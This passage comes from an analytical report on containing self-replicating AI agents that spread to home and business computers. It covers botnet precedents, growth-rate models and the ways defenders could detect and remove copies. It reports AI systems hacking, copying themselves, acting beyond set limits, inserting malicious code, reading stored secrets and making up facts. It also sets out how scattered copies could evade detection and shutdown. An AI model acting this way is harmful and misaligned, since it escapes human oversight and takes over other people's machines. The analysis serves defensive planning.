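Home machines are bad at passing on private weights because their uploads are slow. At 20 Mbit/s, a home PC would need about two hours to send an 18.8 GB file and 13 hours to send the 119 GB of Palisade's larger model. Upload speed hardly matters for an open-weight model, because the next machine can download the weights itself. At 200 Mbit/s, downloading 18.8 GB takes under 13 minutes.

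Home PCs also vary a lot in hardware and software. Gittensor-model-hub's file works only on NVIDIA's newest generation of chips, and Javat and Kazakov had to use Linux to run NVIDIA's fastest software, but most gaming PCs run Windows. More general programs run on nearly everything but are often slower. An agent using whatever machines it found would have to solve many small installation problems, and models under 30B parameters are not reliably good at that.

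Business machines are often better hosts than home computers. They have faster connections, and many stay on overnight. In Hardware Corner's tests, a 96 GB workstation card of the kind engineers and film studios buy ran the sparse 120B model at 221 tokens per second. But larger companies employ people to look for intruders, and their records make it easier to spot a workstation that is busy at 3 a.m. than it would be in a home.

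The same features that make homes poor hosts for any one copy make the whole population of copies hard to quarantine. To isolate a data center, responders can call its operator. For a home PC, they first have to find out that it is infected, then get the internet provider to match its IP address to a customer, and then persuade the customer to act. Cutting off the household's internet would also disconnect its phones, its work computers and perhaps a medical device, and the model would keep running on the PC. A local agent also sends out too little text to stand out in the household's traffic.

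Automatic updates give defenders one fast way to reach scattered machines. Microsoft, Apple and the antivirus companies can send a removal tool to hundreds of millions of computers within days. This may be a better plan than quarantine, but the tool has to recognise the agent's files, and a PC's owner may have installed the same open-weight model deliberately. The tool also won't reach machines that don't receive updates, including any on which the agent has turned updates off.

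### Botnets and illicit mining as precedents

Criminals have run software on millions of other people's computers for years, in networks called botnets. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, infected several million Windows machines and blocked their security updates. Defenders soon took over the internet addresses it used to receive commands, and its creators abandoned it. Six years later, nearly a million machines were still infected. Another network, 911 S5, used home computers to disguise its customers' traffic. By the time American authorities and their partners dismantled it in 2024, its computers had used more than 19 million internet addresses. The number of computers was probably lower, because a home computer's internet address can change.

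Illicit mining networks are a closer comparison, because mining cryptocurrency, like running an AI agent, keeps a computer working hard. The Smominru network had more than 500,000 Windows machines in early 2018, many of them servers. Crackonosh, which spread inside pirated games, reached about 222,000 computers over roughly three years and earned its operators around $2 million. Many of its victims evidently didn't find the malware, even though gamers have more reason than most people to care about a slow PC.

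These networks show that hundreds of thousands of owners can overlook a stranger's program for months or years, but an AI agent might not be able to reach the same scale. A mining program takes up a few megabytes and runs on almost any processor, while a 27B model takes up well over 10 GB and needs a good graphics card or a lot of shared memory. Most machines in a typical botnet couldn't run a model that size at a useful speed.

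Suppose that 2 percent of the computers in a million-machine botnet had a suitable graphics card, and that the agent could use each one for a quarter of the day. These shares are made up. If those 20,000 machines ran a dense 27B model at the RTX 5060 Ti's 31 tokens per second, they would average 155,000 tokens per second over the whole day. That is as much as 2,700 highly active agents produce, but only about a quarter of what NVIDIA claims for a single rack running the much larger Mistral Large 3. The hijacked PCs could raise this output by running several sessions each, but one of the biggest botnets in history would still give an agent roughly the output of a few racks, with a weaker model.

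Shutting down an agent spread across many machines would be far harder than switching off a few racks. Police usually stop botnets by seizing their control servers. In January 2021, investigators in several countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet with more than a million victims, and used them to send an update that later removed the malware from infected machines. A self-hosted agent needs no control server, because each copy uses its own model to decide what to do. But copies can't divide up work or warn each other without communicating, and if they do communicate, defenders can look for the channel and try to take it over.

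## What surviving copies could do, and whether they would spread again

Suppose responders isolate every large data center, and 10,000 copies of a small model keep running on home and office computers. The remainder premise holds only if those copies are too weak to cause a catastrophe and people remove them faster than they spread.

### How much work the copies could do

The estimate below assumes that the agent can use 10,000 hijacked gaming PCs for a quarter of the day, each running a 27B model quantized to 4 bits. The low figure assumes every PC has a mid-range card running one session at 31 tokens per second, the speed measured for the RTX 5060 Ti. The high figure assumes every PC has an RTX 5090 running 16 sessions at once, which is generous. The data center used for comparison draws 100 MW and runs a 675B model at a tenth of the throughput NVIDIA claims, to allow for long contexts.

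| | Average tokens per second | Tokens per day | Equivalent in highly active agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 PCs, low | 77,500 | 6.7 billion | 1,340 |
| 10,000 PCs, high | 2.6 million | 222 billion | 44,000 |
| One 100 MW data center | 50 million | 4.3 trillion | 864,000 |

The data center produces about 19 to 650 times as much text as the PCs, with a model 25 times as large. Colossus 2 has more than twelve times the capacity of that data center. The surviving copies would therefore have a tiny share of the world's AI capacity, though even the low estimate of their output amounts to more than a thousand agents working around the clock.

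Whether a thousand weak agents can replace a few strong ones depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose a task has ten steps and a small model gets each one right 70 percent of the time. A single attempt then succeeds about 3 percent of the time, but a thousand independent attempts would produce about 28 successes. That is plenty for breaking into badly secured machines if nobody responds to failures, but little use against a bank that raises its defences after the third attempt. The attempts also aren't independent, because identical copies tend to fail at the same step for the same reason.

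### Harms that need few agents

Isolation would do most to prevent harms that need a lot of computing, such as automated AI research, which requires large clusters for experiments as well as many capable agents. METR treats AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold as one of two main precursors to an AI takeover. It would also be difficult for copies running on gaming PCs to sustain attacks on many well-defended organisations at once.

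Other harms take only one successful action. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI tested seven models in 122 runs of simulated hacking exercises and found 19 actions outside the limits it had set. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. If such an attempt succeeds, software updates can deliver the code to a large number of other people's computers, and the agent needs no further computing. But AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and the models' filters against misuse in hacking were off. The incident is good evidence that one agent can be enough, but since the models named in the report were frontier models, it is poor evidence that a 27B model could do the same.

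Stolen passwords narrow the gap between strong and weak agents. The agents at OpenAI read 956 stored secrets in July. If a frontier model collects such secrets before its data center is cut off and passes them to small copies outside, the copies can use them with little skill until somebody changes them. But advice on building a weapon depends on the knowledge stored in the model, and small models store much less, so the danger there comes from a large model on an overlooked server.

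### Rogue replication

METR researchers Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes described this threat in November 2024 as "rogue replication". METR uses the term for AI systems that can acquire the resources they need to operate independently of humans, keep those resources and evade shutdown. The idea goes back to a 2023 METR framework that, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), covers agents that acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles.

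An agent that rents its hardware needs an income. At $1.50 an hour, in the middle of the range Palisade paid for the accelerator that ran its 27B model, one machine costs $36 a day. If the agent earned a hypothetical $60 a day, it would have $24 a day left over and would need 45 days to save a month's rent for a second machine. A population of such agents would double every 45 days, which is slow enough for banks and hosting companies to interfere.

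It isn't clear that agents can earn money reliably. Bollinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent developed an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store at a cost of about $1,000, with one unnecessary human intervention. The agent cut its own running costs tenfold, and it made up a phone number instead of asking its operators for the real one. But publishing an app doesn't show that an agent can make a profit on it. In late 2025, METR noted that agents able to do hour-long programming tasks still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

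Copies that steal computing power don't need income to pay for it. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that runs open-weight models on the machines it takes over, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing extra. AI providers can't stop the worm by refusing service, because it doesn't use their services.

### What has changed since 2024

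AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules while models have become much better at it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The company reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the safeguard thresholds in 2026, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

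In November 2025, METR thought rogue replication was very unlikely to become possible within six months. Its argument used time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's worst-case projection for OpenAI's models was 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, which it considered too low for rogue replication. It also expected agents to do worse with police and fraud investigators working against them than on tests.

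That forecast has expired, and METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is less comforting. It found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, and METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. But the later report assessed whether agents could start unauthorised deployments on an employer's computers, which is easier than keeping a population of agents running on the open internet.

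According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model's success rate on simplified laboratory replication tasks rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent by summer 2025. Models were better at obtaining money and computing than at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. AISI thought models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, and had not seen one try to do so spontaneously.

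Palisade tested the whole sequence, from breaking into a deliberately weak server to starting a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of the attempts it didn't refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. Both Claude models were installing an open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights. Of the open-weight models that tried to copy themselves, the 27B model succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts and the 122B model in 9 of 47.

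The 122B model gained full control of the target in 64 percent of attempts but produced a working copy in only 19 percent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* says that failures after the break-in typically came from transfers timing out or agents running out of context. Better control software might fix both problems without a better model, so these models may be able to succeed more often than the 2026 rates suggest. But the targets were weak, so the models would probably succeed less often on the internet.

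### A simple growth model

If each copy makes new copies at a steady rate and people remove copies at a steady rate, the number of copies after t days is:

N(t) = N₀ × e^((r − c)t)

N₀ is the number of copies at the start, r is the number of new copies each copy makes per day, and c is the share of copies that people remove per day. The number e is about 2.718.

In an invented case where r is 0.2 and c is 0.1, the population grows by about 10 percent a day and doubles in about 7 days. If responders remove 99 percent of 10,000 copies at once, the remaining 100 grow back to 10,000 in about 46 days. If they remove 99.9 percent, regrowth takes about 69 days. Leaving ten times fewer survivors adds only about 23 days, because the survivors multiply at the same rate as before.

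For lasting containment, c must exceed r. If defenders raised c to 0.3 and r stayed at 0.2, the 100 survivors would shrink to a single copy in 46 days. Without the initial cut, reducing 10,000 copies to one would take 92 days. A large cut therefore helps much more when defenders are already removing copies faster than they spread. On its own, it has a permanent effect only if it lowers r or raises c.

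Chance matters once very few copies are left. If the rates are constant and r is greater than c, the probability that n copies eventually die out is (c ÷ r)ⁿ. In the invented case, that probability is 50 percent for a single survivor, 12.5 percent for three, and effectively zero for 100.

The model would be too pessimistic if agents needed each other's help to spread. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) argues that collaboration creates a population threshold for takeoff. This resembles the Allee effect in biology, in which some animals can't find mates or defend themselves once their numbers fall too low. If agents had such a threshold, one large cut could push them below it, and they would die out even if nobody raised c. But a copy that can do every step alone has no obvious threshold, and Palisade's chain of copies advanced one machine at a time.

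### What the spreading rate might be

The rate r is roughly the number of suitable machines a copy finds each day multiplied by its chance of taking over each one. At the 27B model's 33 percent success rate, r would be 0.2 if each copy found 0.6 suitable machines a day, or about four a week. Nobody has measured how many suitable machines a copy would find on the real internet. If every copy could make another each hour, roughly the pace of Palisade's chain, a single copy would become more than 16 million in a day, so the supply of suitable machines would limit the spread.

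Experiments with Guan and colleagues' worm give a rough estimate of r for one network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports fifteen seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, in which the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. If each run started from one copy and nobody removed any, r averaged about 0.44 a day, so the number of copies doubled about every 1.6 days. The researchers had deliberately made the network vulnerable, so r should be lower on an ordinary company's network. However, the worm was running out of machines to infect by the end, so its early growth must have been faster.

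The worm can infect machines without a graphics card, because a hijacked computer with a good one can run the model for copies on weaker devices. This greatly increases the number of suitable targets. But if defenders remove the well-equipped computer, they could disable all the copies that depend on it.

Isolating data centers would sharply lower r for agents that need servers with large accelerators, because most of those servers would be unreachable. The effect would end when the servers reconnected, unless their owners had fixed the security holes by then. Isolation would hardly change r for agents that spread between gaming PCs.

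### Finding the copies

Copies that spread are easier to find than copies that stay still. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* lists signs that defenders could look for: large file transfers, unusual activity on graphics processors, newly started model-serving software and scanning for other machines. According to the paper, these signs are hard to use because the agents moved files by several methods and set up each copy differently, and because companies that work with AI transfer large models every day.

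Defenders could search for copies in several kinds of records:

- *Network traffic.* AI providers can look for suspicious use of their models, and internet companies can look for scanning. A dormant copy with its own model produces neither.
- *Power use.* A gaming card that runs all night leaves a mark on a smart meter, but so do an electric heater and a cryptocurrency miner.
- *Payments.* Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for billing anomalies and for cryptocurrency wallets whose activity doesn't fit human patterns. This works for agents that rent computers, much less well for those that steal computing power.
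- *Public signals.* Victims publish incident reports, and users post odd conversations with AI systems.

The last of these already has a working example. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, according to Bollinger and colleagues. Those incidents involved ordinary deployed systems that deceived users or ignored instructions, not escaped copies. The same method might find an escaped agent, but only if the agent talks to people as well as computers.

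Any single signal would produce far too many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 of 100 million homes host a copy, and a power-use test catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. The test would flag 9,000 infected homes and about a million uninfected ones. Investigators could then check the flagged homes for scanning. If that test also caught 90 percent but wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent, about 8,100 infected homes and 1,000 uninfected ones would remain. This result depends on the two tests making independent mistakes. Investigators would also need power records from the electricity company and traffic records from the internet provider, and in most countries neither company could simply hand them over.

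Bollinger and colleagues judge that replication across infrastructure is hard to detect with public information alone, but much more feasible to detect with regulators' access to private data. They warn that nobody has validated their detection methods on a real case.

Agents with money could be harder to find than those on hijacked PCs. They could rent servers from many small hosting companies under different names, and if each group of agents kept its own accounts and passwords, investigators who found one group would learn little about the rest. A population large enough to do serious damage would still have to earn and spend a lot. Ten thousand accelerators at $36 a day each would cost about $130 million a year, and payments of that size attract attention even when split up.

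### Removing them

In the growth model, cleaning a machine raises c because it removes a copy, but another copy can infect the machine the next day if it still has the same security hole. Patching the hole lowers r for the whole population, because every copy then finds fewer machines it can use.

With r at 0.2 and c at 0.1, patching half of the suitable machines would cut r to 0.1 and stop the growth. In general, defenders have to patch a share greater than 1 − c ÷ r, the formula epidemiologists use for the share of people to vaccinate. If r were 0.44, the worm's rate in the laboratory, and c stayed at 0.1, that threshold would be 77 percent.

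Faster cleaning alone may not stop the spread. *AgentWorm* (2026) models malicious instructions that pass between interacting AI agents, which is a different threat but follows the same mathematics. Even with the most resistant model tested, each infected agent would at first infect two others per round of interactions. If operators cleaned half the infected agents every round, new infections would still initially outnumber removals four to one.

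*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says that ordinary measures still interrupt the worm's spread. Without cutting off a data center, network owners can patch machines, revoke stolen passwords, disconnect infected computers and divide their networks into separate segments. But the worm also read public security warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training ended. The worm can therefore learn from a published fix where unpatched machines are weak, so defenders have to install fixes before it can use them.

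Both rates would also change during a long campaign. Defenders would find the easy copies first, so c would tend to fall as more of the remaining copies were on neglected machines, like the computers still infected with Conficker six years later. If the surviving copies could download a better open-weight model, r might rise. Delay helps defenders only if they patch machines faster than the available models improve.

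### Defenders would lose their AI too

People searching for scattered copies would want AI to read network logs, examine suspicious files and write fixes. Most of these searchers use models hosted in data centers, so isolating all large sites would switch those models off. It would also interrupt many of the cloud services that collect security alerts and distribute software updates. Those services are the fastest way to clean and patch home computers.

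A broad cut could therefore lower c just when defenders most need to raise it. If c fell from 0.1 to 0.05 in the invented case and r didn't change, the 99 percent cut would set the copies back 31 days instead of 46. The cut might still be worthwhile against an agent whose main strength was inside the data centers, but it could do more harm than good if most copies were already outside.

The obvious reply is to keep a few trusted sites running, and they wouldn't have to be large. At the reduced throughput in the capacity estimate, a 10 MW site would produce 432 billion tokens a day, nearly twice the high estimate for 10,000 hijacked PCs, and would run a much stronger model. Ten megawatts is less than 0.1% of the power capacity on Epoch AI's list of AI sites. Hugging Face's investigators did something similar on a small scale in July, when they ran an open-weight model on their own hardware.

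This seems right as far as computing power goes. Knowing which sites to trust is harder, especially if the agent had administrator passwords before anyone noticed it. Defenders would also have reason to avoid using the model that went rogue, or a closely related one, to search for its copies. They could choose sites in advance and store clean copies of several models offline, along with what they need to send out updates.

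The trusted sites would still need some connection to the outside to read other people's logs and deliver fixes. With most other data centers offline, they would be among the few places where a surviving copy could find a large cluster, so their connections would need much tighter limits than usual.
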